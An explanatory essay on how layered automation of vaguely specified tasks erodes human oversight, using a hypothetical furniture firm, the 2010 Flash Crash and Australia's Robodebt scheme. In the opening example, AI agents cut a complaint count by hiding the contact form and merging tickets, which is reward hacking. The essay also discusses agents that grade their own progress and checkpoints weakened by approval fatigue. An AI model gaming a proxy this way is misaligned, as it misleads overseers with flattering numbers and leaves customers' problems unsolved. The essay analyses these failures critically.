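# Multi-layer automation of underspecified tasks and the loss of human oversight

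## Vague tasks, layers of automation and human checkpoints

An underspecified task is one whose instructions leave out things that matter to the person who set it. Most requests people make of one another are underspecified. "Tidy the office before the visitors come" doesn't mention keeping the contracts on the desk out of the bin, but the person tidying already knows to do that or asks. Machines have had less of this background knowledge, so for a long time organisations gave them narrow jobs and kept people in between. Increasingly, organisations now join automated components into chains, with each component's output feeding the next. Each component fills the gaps in its instructions with its own guess or measurement, and the points where someone might have noticed a bad guess tend to disappear. Stock markets and welfare offices had this problem years before ChatGPT, and companies that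 hand software, research or whole business functions to AI now have it too, with far vaguer instructions.

A layer is one automated component in such a chain, which takes its input from another component or passes its output to one. Some layers are ordinary programs, such as a few lines of code that compare two numbers. Others are agents, AI models that plan and take actions over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an agent can have a user above it and be the user of another agent below. In a long chain, perhaps only the request at the top comes from a person.

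### One instruction, four layers

Suppose a manager at an online furniture firm tells the firm's new AI system to "reduce customer complaints". She wants sofas to arrive on time and with no parts missing, so that customers have less to complain about, but her instruction omits this. It also leaves open what counts as a complaint (perhaps a support ticket, an angry phone call, or a customer leaving without a word), how large a reduction would be enough, and what the firm would refuse to do to achieve it.

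A planning agent receives the instruction first. It needs a quantity to plan with, and the firm's support software already counts tickets, so the agent turns "complaints" into "support tickets per week" and "reduce" into "30 per cent fewer by the end of the quarter". The ticket count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants. It is a reasonable one, because in an ordinary month tickets rise when deliveries go wrong.

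The planner then splits the target among several other agents without passing on the manager's own sentence. The agent that runs the website receives only "cut tickets by 30 per cent". It has no tools for speeding up the warehouse but can edit the contact page, so it puts the complaint form behind a login, asks for an order number, and adds six help articles that a customer has to click through first. The instructions also don't define a separate complaint, so the agent that manages the ticket queue merges every message from the same household into one ticket. Each change has a plausible justification. For example, order numbers help support staff, and some customers find their answer in the help pages.

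The next layer is an automated check, a program or model that approves, blocks or flags another component's work. This one compares the week's ticket count with the target and passes the work once the count is low enough. In effect, it defines success as a low enough ticket count, although nobody at the firm chose that definition. The last layer is a dashboard, where the manager sees the count as a falling green line.

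Suppose 2,000 customers a week have a problem and half of them file a ticket, making 1,000 tickets. If the form becomes hard to find and only 32 per cent file, the count drops to 640. That more than meets the target, but the firm still lets down the same 2,000 people. The ticket count is the number of customers with a problem multiplied by the share who manage to report it. The manager wanted to reduce the number of customers with problems, but the agents had tools to change the share who report them. If the warehouse then gets worse, so that 2,500 customers a week have a problem, and only a quarter of them get through the form, the count falls again to 625 and the dashboard shows the best week so far.

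Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way the task's author would reject. The name comes from AI systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which uses theories from criminology to study the behaviour, credits Amodei and colleagues' 2016 work with getting it recognised as a practical safety problem. Skalse and colleagues formally defined it in 2022. As *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises their definition, a proxy is unhackable only when raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the real goal. The furniture firm's ticket count is hackable because it can improve while the warehouse gets worse.

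Security agencies describe the same pattern. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services". The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as the first guidance on AI agents from that group of allies (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). According to Haunted Lighthouse (2026), one of its examples is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they force reboots.

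The uptime agent works alone, whereas the furniture firm's problem is partly that no single component did the whole wrong thing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes reward misspecification, where designers give a system an incomplete objective, from reward hacking, where the system exploits the loophole. At the firm, the planner misspecified the objective and the website agent exploited the loophole. Someone who checked each component afterwards would find that it had followed its instructions. A capable model that read the manager's own sentence would very likely identify hiding the form as cheating, but the website agent never read that sentence.

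Tomašev and colleagues describe this using a term from the study of human organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They worry that when agent A delegates to B and B to C, a small mismatch of intent passes down the line because each agent treats the request as acceptable and forwards it. They want agents to notice when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous, and to query it or ask for a human, which would help here. They also suggest splitting a task until every piece has an output that someone can verify precisely, with a formal proof or an automated test, for example. This might not help, because "tickets per week" is perfectly verifiable and a planner looking for verifiable pieces will find it even sooner. Someone also has to check whether the pieces still add up to the task.

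### Approving, watching, reading the results

A human checkpoint is a point where work stops, or where someone can stop it, until a person has judged it. Before the furniture firm started using the AI system, it had two. A support supervisor read every proposed change to the contact page before it went live. On Fridays, the manager read twenty randomly chosen complaints before she signed off the support team's plan for the following week.

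How much a person in such a position can do depends on what happens if they do nothing. If the supervisor must approve each action, the form stays where it is until they approve the change. If the supervisor only watches a feed of changes and has a stop button, the change goes through unless they spot one bad edit among forty good ones in time. A person who sees only the results, like the manager with her dashboard, is not a checkpoint, because by then the form has been out of reach for weeks. The most she can do is reverse the change, and only if the results show that something is wrong.

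The everyday phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between these. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use it for any arrangement in which people take an active part in operating a system, from authorising a consequential action to labelling data. They add that having a human overseer doesn't guarantee oversight. When separate models plan, execute and evaluate, important information can get buried in the exchanges between them before any person sees an output.

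Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machinery remotely, and the levels of self-driving cars belong to the same tradition. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user, in order of rising autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver's role is already quite different from that of the furniture firm's supervisor. The agent consults the approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. It may be hard for the agent to tell what is consequential, and moving a web form would probably not qualify. The observer has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues insist that the role is a design decision,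 separate from the agent's capability, so a very able agent can still have to ask before every step. They grant that a person may sometimes make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the person to follow.

What a checkpoint is worth can be put as a formula. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from a decision as

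expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure of the system, H is harm, A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is how severe the harm is. The first term is the chance that the system gets something wrong. The middle term is the chance that the mistake turns into harm, and on their assumptions it equals the chance that the system actually carries out the faulty output. Checkpoints work on that middle term. A supervisor who refuses the new contact page leaves the planner's target as bad as it was, and keeps it away from the customers.

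Srivastava and Sah score who decides (a human decides, a human approves, or the system decides), how easily people can override the system, and how fast they detect a failure. They set A, the overall level of automation, to the worst of the three scores. By that rule, a system with a stop button beside a screen that nobody watches counts as fully automated, which seems right. Their example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which in August 2012 lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before its staff halted a faulty program. Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, but in a chain of layers it often will. The furniture firm's new layers removed the supervisor and also created the bad target.

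### Why checkpoints go

The firm removed its human checkpoints one at a time, without anyone deciding to stop looking at complaints. It did so to save money, to work faster, and because the record so far had been good.

Srivastava and Sah divide the full cost of an automated decision into three parts: running the system, human oversight and expected loss. They say an organisation should weigh all three. The first two are regular expenses, such as the supervisor's monthly pay, but the third is only an estimate until a loss occurs. A manager who cuts oversight therefore sees the saving at once.

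Speed does more damage to oversight, because a supervisor who can properly read ten changes a day cannot keep up with agents that propose forty. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Tomašev and colleagues call human expertise a possible bottleneck, since checking long records of a model's reasoning is tiring and tired people miss errors. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention of a person who must approve many routine requests, means that a checkpoint can remain formally in place after it has stopped working. The obvious remedy is to have another model approve the requests. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* gives an example from programming, where the Auto-review feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passes the final approval to a separate reviewer agent. Osmani writes that verification of larger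 tasks is coming to rely less on the person and more on evidence that the agent itself can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots.

After three quiet months, the good record also makes the supervisor's approvals look like a formality. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic research reposted by The Greek Courier, describes a similar gradual shift among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The default settings require users to approve each action by hand, but users do this less as they gain experience. The researchers interpret this as growing trust, though they allow that some of it may reflect how people prefer to set up the product. Such trust can be well earned, but at the furniture firm the good record consists of green weeks on a dashboard that shows the proxy, so the manager is persuaded to give up her Friday reading by a hacked number.

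Approvals have the same flaw. Mitchell and colleagues point out that clicking "approve" is only a stand-in for somebody having checked an action and found it correct. If developers train or judge a system by how often people approve its plans, it can drift towards plans that are easy to skim.

### What feedback is left

Feedback is any signal from results that reaches someone able to correct the system, so an angry post that nobody at the firm reads is not feedback. The furniture firm got unusually direct feedback from its customers' complaints, but made the mistake of setting its agents to minimise them. As the number of complaints fell, the firm stopped hearing about its customers' problems.

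Other kinds of feedback can survive, at very different speeds. Customers who can't find the contact form may complain to a consumer body or a newspaper. An auditor who phones fifty recent buyers can learn in an afternoon about problems that have been missing from the dashboard for months. Auditors can also test the human checkers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. Lost customers eventually show up in revenue, but the drop may come two quarters later, when few people will connect it with a contact page. Courts are slower still and need a claimant with the patience to sue, but a judge can order a firm or a government to stop even when its dashboard shows no problem.

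Automated alerts are the fastest checks and the easiest to fool, because they cover only what someone set them up to monitor. An alert for a sudden rise in tickets would never have fired. The problem is worse when the component that does the work also decides when the work is finished. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes a "progress mirage" in agents that grade themselves over long runs, where the agent's own verdict becomes another hackable proxy and a more capable agent gets better at satisfying it while external results don't improve. The furniture firm's check was a separate program, but this helped very little because the check and the agents used the same target.

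### Five questions

A stock exchange, a benefits office and a coding agent have little in common on the surface. To compare them, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. What did the instructions leave vague?
2. What did the system measure instead?
3. Which human checkpoint went, and why?
4. What feedback remained, and did it reach anyone who could act on it?
5. How did errors grow, or what caught them?

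The last question needs the most care because errors can grow in at least three ways. A system may repeat the same mistake for every customer. Later layers may build on an early misreading, so that small error rates compound over a long chain. Several components may also share a model, a dataset or an assumption and fail together, in which case another automated check that shares it will catch very little.

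## The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, fell about 1,000 points, and some $1 trillion of market value was briefly lost (CNNMoney, 2010). Investors had been nervous all day about European government debt, but no news that afternoon could explain such a rapid fall. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs published joint findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which identified an automated selling program as a major factor in the crash.

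The layers in this case belonged to different owners, and nobody had designed them as a whole. A mutual fund company's program sold to trading firms' programs, which traded with one another and with programs in other markets, all through an exchange's computer.

### An order with no price in it

The fund company, Waddell & Reed of Kansas, wanted to protect the shares it held against a further fall, so it placed an order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the seller gains when the index drops.

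According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, which quotes the staff report, the program's rule was to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The rule has a sensible purpose, because a seller who is never more than about a tenth of the market shouldn't move it much. But it doesn't include slowing down if the price is collapsing, which any human trader would take for granted.

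According to the staff report, the fund company had earlier sold a similar number of contracts over more than five hours, entering some orders by hand and using several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. On 6 May, a single program started at 2:32 p.m. and finished in about twenty minutes. The sale did not need to be that fast. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the aim as selling everything before the market closed at 4 p.m.

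### Why volume was a poor proxy

The fund company needed to know how many contracts other investors were willing to buy and hold. Volume measures how often contracts change hands, but on an ordinary day the two tend to rise together, which makes volume a usable proxy.

High-frequency traders can raise trading volume without adding buyers who want to keep what they buy. These firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they try not to hold much for long. Suppose one of them buys 100 contracts from the fund company and sells them a second later to another, which sells them to a third. The volume is now 300, but nobody has bought the contracts to keep.

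An example with invented numbers shows how this could speed up the program. Ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells changes hands fifteen times within the minute, including the program's own sale.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells 9% | Trades in those contracts | New volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 13,500 | 23,500 |
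| 2 | 23,500 | 2,115 | 31,725 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 41,725 | 3,755 | 56,325 | 66,325 |
| 4 | 66,325 | 5,969 | 89,535 | 99,535 |

By the fourth minute the program is selling more than six times as fast as in the first, though no additional investors want to own the contracts. Sales keep accelerating only if 9 per cent times the number of trades per contract exceeds one, which takes at least twelve trades. If each contract changes hands only five times, volume settles at about 18,000 contracts a minute and the program's sales at about 1,600.

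The real volume also climbed steeply. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, counted 73,880 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 p.m. New York time, 161,723 in the next five and 247,653 in the five after that. A program selling exactly 9 per cent of the volume would have gone from about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 4,500. Frightened investors produced some of that volume too, so the figures don't show how much the loop added.

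The best evidence that traders were passing contracts back and forth comes from the last seconds of the fall. The staff found that in the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their net holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account in the E-mini market over four days and found that the high-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could pass the 75,000 contracts to other traders but would not keep them.

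### The fall and the recovery

From 2:32, the fund company's program sold E-minis to high-frequency traders, longer-term buyers, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. As the arbitrageurs bought E-minis, they sold shares or units in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchanges.

At about 2:42 the E-mini began to fall faster, and it lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. Trading volume was very high, but buyers' standing orders in the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. At 4,500 contracts a minute, the program alone would have used those up in fourteen seconds.

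At that second, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08, the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

The pause covered only the futures market, and many individual shares kept falling. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Such prices came from "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that dealers post when they don't want to trade. With every serious order gone, the exchanges' computers matched customers' orders against these quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their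 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, many of which had come from small investors.

### What people could see and do

Staff at Waddell & Reed knew how much the program still had to sell and could have stopped it, but its rule set no price at which it would pause for their decision. The earlier five-hour sale had a human checkpoint because traders entered orders by hand and could see how each one went.

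Traders at other firms didn't know that such a large seller was in the market. They could see standing orders at ten price levels on either side of the last trade, but not who had placed them, so a stream of sales from one fund company looked the same as sales by a thousand investors who had all heard bad news. Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of some SPY trades reached the public data feed with growing delays during the crash, up to 90 seconds.

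*Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) recounts from the staff report that many firms' programs had limits that stopped them trading when prices moved too far too fast. This was prudent for each firm, since it gave the staff time to work out whether the prices were real. But the fund company's program had no such limit and kept selling, and each firm that paused left it with fewer buyers.

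The exchange could tell the accounts apart, and its staff soon picked out the sale. It "superficially appeared to be anomalous activity", according to an internal document that Reuters obtained and NBC5 carried. But the steepest part of the fall lasted only three and a half minutes. Staff could notice in that time that something was badly wrong, but they hardly had time to find the cause, let alone decide whose orders to refuse.

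### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) objected to the staff report the day after its release, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini volume. The fund company accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the bottom, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group owned the exchange and had an obvious interest in disputing the report, which had located the trigger in its market. In 2015 it still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

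The figures are hard to dismiss, and they rule out the crudest version of the story, in which one program simply pushed the market down. But they fit the staff's account better than the exchange suggested. A share below 5 per cent in the worst minutes means that the program had sold a good part of its first 35,000 contracts earlier, while it was still using up the buyers. The 40,000 it sold during the recovery did little visible harm because buyers had come back. The same rule at a similar pace was dangerous at 2:44 and fairly harmless at 2:50, and the program couldn't distinguish the two situations from volume. The exchange's weakest point is the 1.3 per cent figure, which divides a one-way sale by a total that includes all the contracts traders passed back and forth.

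Some also suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between these firms' trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before, while the relation for slower market makers changed. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kirilenko's co-author Albert Kyle, argues that the firms' positions were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. They bought in the first minutes, which softened the fall, and then sold, which made it worse. Kyle also supports the volume loop explanation, writing that the passing around of contracts sped up the 75,000-contract sale and "probably" increased its effect on prices.

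Bart Zhou Yueshen and Albert Menkveld, who had the fund company's own trading data, think the links between markets matter more. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that just before the crash, prices for the same stocks drifted apart across venues, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. With the arbitrageurs gone, the fund company was selling to fewer buyers than it needed. At the worst point, sellers were offering E-minis more than 1 per cent below what buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen estimates that selling into this gap cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, so it was also a victim of the crash.

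In April 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader working in London. Sarao had been "spoofing", which means placing large orders with no intention of trading, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. His program kept big sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for over four hours on 6 May 2010 and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. Its orders totalled $170 million to over $200 million, which was 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders on display. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and agreed to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced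 him to a year of home detention, after "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that his orders caused the crash. His program cancelled them at 2:40, about two minutes before the plunge began. Aldrich and colleagues analyzed the entire order book at millisecond resolution and found that orders so far from the current price had almost no relation to later price changes. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, though they can't rule out that some trading program reacted to those distant orders. They find the data consistent with the staff's explanation that a large sale was carried out disruptively in an already unsettled market.

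The sell program probably contributed to the crash, although buyers were already withdrawing for other reasons. Its rule tied the speed of selling to trading volume, which rose while buyers disappeared. Nobody has established how much of the Dow's 1,000-point fall this caused.

### Pauses that don't wait for a person

The exchange's computer triggered the five-second pause automatically. Some investors leave standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger others in a cascade. If a cascade was about to move the E-mini more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent, the computer stopped matching orders. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens the day. Five seconds gave people very little time to think, but it let new buy orders collect before the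 next sale. The pause may have turned the market, but this is less certain than the timing suggests. Aldrich and colleagues point out that the data feed began labelling late SPY reports as late at almost the same time, and tentatively suggest that this may have reassured traders.

Shares had no equivalent. A market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all trading after a large fall, had existed since the crash of 1987, but it required a 10 per cent drop in the Dow, and a drop of that size did not trigger it after 2:30 p.m. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013, price bands began to replace these pauses. A share can't trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, which for most large companies is 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds,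 trading in the share stops for five minutes. With such a band, Accenture could not have traded at a cent. The market-wide rules also changed, and a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for fifteen minutes, long enough for people to telephone one another, check whether a price is real and switch off a program.

The price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when they paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs couldn't price a fund when trading kept stopping in it or in some of the shares it held. The market-wide breaker, which also relied on a proxy, the official S&P 500, didn't trigger that morning. SEC staff found, in a study reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, that the index was still using the previous day's closing prices for shares that had not yet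 opened. It therefore probably showed a smaller fall than products that followed live prices, and that fall never reached the 7 per cent needed to halt trading. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the breaker halted the market on four days, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the next year that it had worked as intended.

The other main reform screens orders before they reach the market. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to run automated checks on every order and to block any that would put a customer over a credit limit or that has an obviously wrong price or size. These checks work only if a firm sets them up properly. Knight Capital was already subject to the rule when it lost $440 million in August 2012, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. The checks also apply to each order separately. The Chicago exchange already had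 caps on order size and bands on order prices on 6 May 2010, and CME Group reported that they operated as designed. Waddell & Reed's program sold its 75,000 contracts in small orders that fell within such limits.

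## Robodebt, Australia's automated debt notices

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a computer program between 2015 and 2019 to compare old tax records with welfare payments, and sent debt notices to people who seemed to have been overpaid. The program calculated many of these debts by an unreliable and unlawful method. Unlike the trading firms of May 2010, which had minutes to notice that something was wrong, Australian officials had four years, during which their own staff, several lawyers, the newspapers and a tribunal all told them. The fullest account comes from a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of its findings.

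The Department of Human Services paid benefits through offices called Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services handled policy and law. In May 2015 the government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments from people who had declared their earnings incorrectly. Human Services planned to examine 866,857 possible cases from three financial years.

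By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that each employer had reported, often for a whole year, so someone had to decide how to split it into fortnights. Human Services planned to divide it evenly. The officials who wrote the cabinet proposal left this out and falsely told ministers that the way income was assessed would not change. Cabinet therefore approved a savings target and a vague description of how to reach it.

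### What compliance officers used to do

Human Services had compared its files with tax records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If they couldn't explain the difference, the officer used legal powers to make the employer supply detailed pay records before deciding whether the recipient owed a debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), officers seldom averaged a person's income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular.

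Under Robodebt, officers no longer read the file, talked to the recipient or contacted the employer. Instead, a letter told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply acceptable details, the program averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt. In September 2016 Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, sending out as many cases in a week as its officers had reviewed in a year. The department had not tested the online screens on users.

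Officers had previously needed evidence of a debt before raising one. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Human Services' website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, because the savings depended on keeping officers out of the process.

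Not replying counted against recipients, although often the reason was that the letter had gone to an old address. In pilots in 2015, about 60 per cent of people did not respond. Replying could be just as risky, because some people logged on, saw a correct total for the year and confirmed it without being warned that the program would then average it.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and calculates an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the worker earned nothing.

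To calculate the debt, we can use simplified benefit rules in which the full payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | A$50 |
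| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

Thirteen supposed overpayments of A$450 come to A$5,850. Human Services routinely added a 10 per cent penalty, which makes A$6,435. The worker owes nothing.

The annual total is right, so a worker who checks it will find no mistake. Averaging also understates the worker's earnings in the first half of the year, but the worker drew no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt in the second half. A second worker who really did earn A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits would have the same A$26,000 on the tax record and would owe the money. The program couldn't tell the two apart from an annual total, though an officer could have with the employer's pay records. Exact dates of employment would also have prevented the first worker's false debt by placing the A$26,000 in the thirteen fortnights worked, at A$2,000 each, but employers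 didn't have to report anything more precise than the financial year.

The flaw was obvious enough that a contributor to The Conversation, who wrote about averaging in 2017, recalls thinking that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that". Human Services already had a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. The department therefore knew, before the scheme began, that averaging almost never gave the right amount. The figure doesn't mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing, because some of the differences may have been small and some debts may have come out too low.

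By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of everyone who had gone through it. At their old pace, officers would have needed about five years to review that many files.

### What happened to a false debt

Later steps proceeded as if the debt were correct. Officials justified the penalty by assuming that anyone with a debt had failed to report income. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before automatic deductions from their payments began, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. For others, Human Services could order the tax office or a bank to hand over money directly, and a computer generated the vast majority of those orders. Human Services could also stop a debtor from leaving the country.

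Private debt collectors pursued people who didn't respond. The government paid three firms A$11.6 million between 2015 and 2021. It paid them on commission, so they earned more by recovering more and had little reason to check whether a debt was real. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* reports that the inquiry saw a conflict of interest in the commissions.

Debt collectors pursued Rhys Cauzzo, a young man in Melbourne, over about A$17,000. According to The New Daily's (2023) account of the inquiry's report, they sent him six letters and phoned him thirteen times in the weeks before he took his own life in January 2017. The government later reduced the debt to zero. Human Services had known since September 2015 that he had depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, and the inquiry found that his file should have carried a marker for vulnerable people.

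Some compliance officers were still involved, but they had lost most of their power to correct errors. A whistleblower reported in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to compare the program's results with evidence that a recipient or employer had already provided. This mattered because the program had faults besides averaging, such as counting earnings twice when it failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same employer.

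Senior managers judged the scheme by the number of completed reviews and the amount saved. The department told a Senate committee that its performance indicator for the online system was the level of savings, according to the Parliament of Australia. By that measure, a false debt counted as much as a real one, and the best result was a frightened person paying without arguing. The scheme used average income as a proxy for actual income and dollars claimed as a proxy for overpayments found.

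### Warnings that reached the wrong people

At the furniture firm in the opening example, the complaints stopped. Robodebt, by contrast, had loud critics, many of them precise, but their warnings went to people who could ignore them, hide them or deal with one case at a time.

Lawyers at Social Services gave the earliest warning in late 2014, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief. The version signed on 20 February 2015 by Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, still mentioned that the law would need to change. Eleven days later, a draft of the cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. The pilot results might have reopened the question that year, because far fewer people replied than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results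 for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it. The inquiry couldn't establish whether Campbell heard the results some other way.

Front-line staff noticed the errors early because they saw individual files. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, then to her directors, and on 25 January 2017 to Campbell. That same day, Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Throughout 2016, reports to the minister had described the record number of reviews but left out the staff's concerns.

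Many people complained publicly that December and January. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, and explained why averaging gave wrong answers. Tudge made the system easier to use and added a manual step before averaging, but kept the averaging and the reversed burden of proof. His office also used the media against recipients who had complained. Human Services defended its letters by saying that about 80 per cent had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate. Neither figure reliably measures the letters' accuracy, because the 80 per cent included debts that the program had produced by averaging.

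The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services supplied a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or case, and it withheld the 2014 advice. When the ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the information available. Ministers quoted this finding for two years to anyone who questioned the scheme, so the misled inquiry helped Robodebt more than no inquiry would have. The ombudsman's office raised legality again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave the subject out of its next report.

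Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they had the confidence and could work out what had happened from notices that didn't explain the calculation. Some won, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those recipients' debts but kept averaging other people's income, and it did not appeal the rulings to a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, so later recipients had no way of knowing that others had won with the same argument.

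In January 2017, an acting head of Human Services asked internal lawyers for advice on averaging. The inquiry found that Campbell stopped the work because she feared the ombudsman would learn that the scheme was unlawful. In August 2018, an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Social Services never asked for a final version and did nothing about the draft.

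Two Federal Court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, Human Services recalculated the debt to nil, hoping this would end the case, as it had at the tribunal. But its lawyers persuaded it to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before that settlement became formal, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

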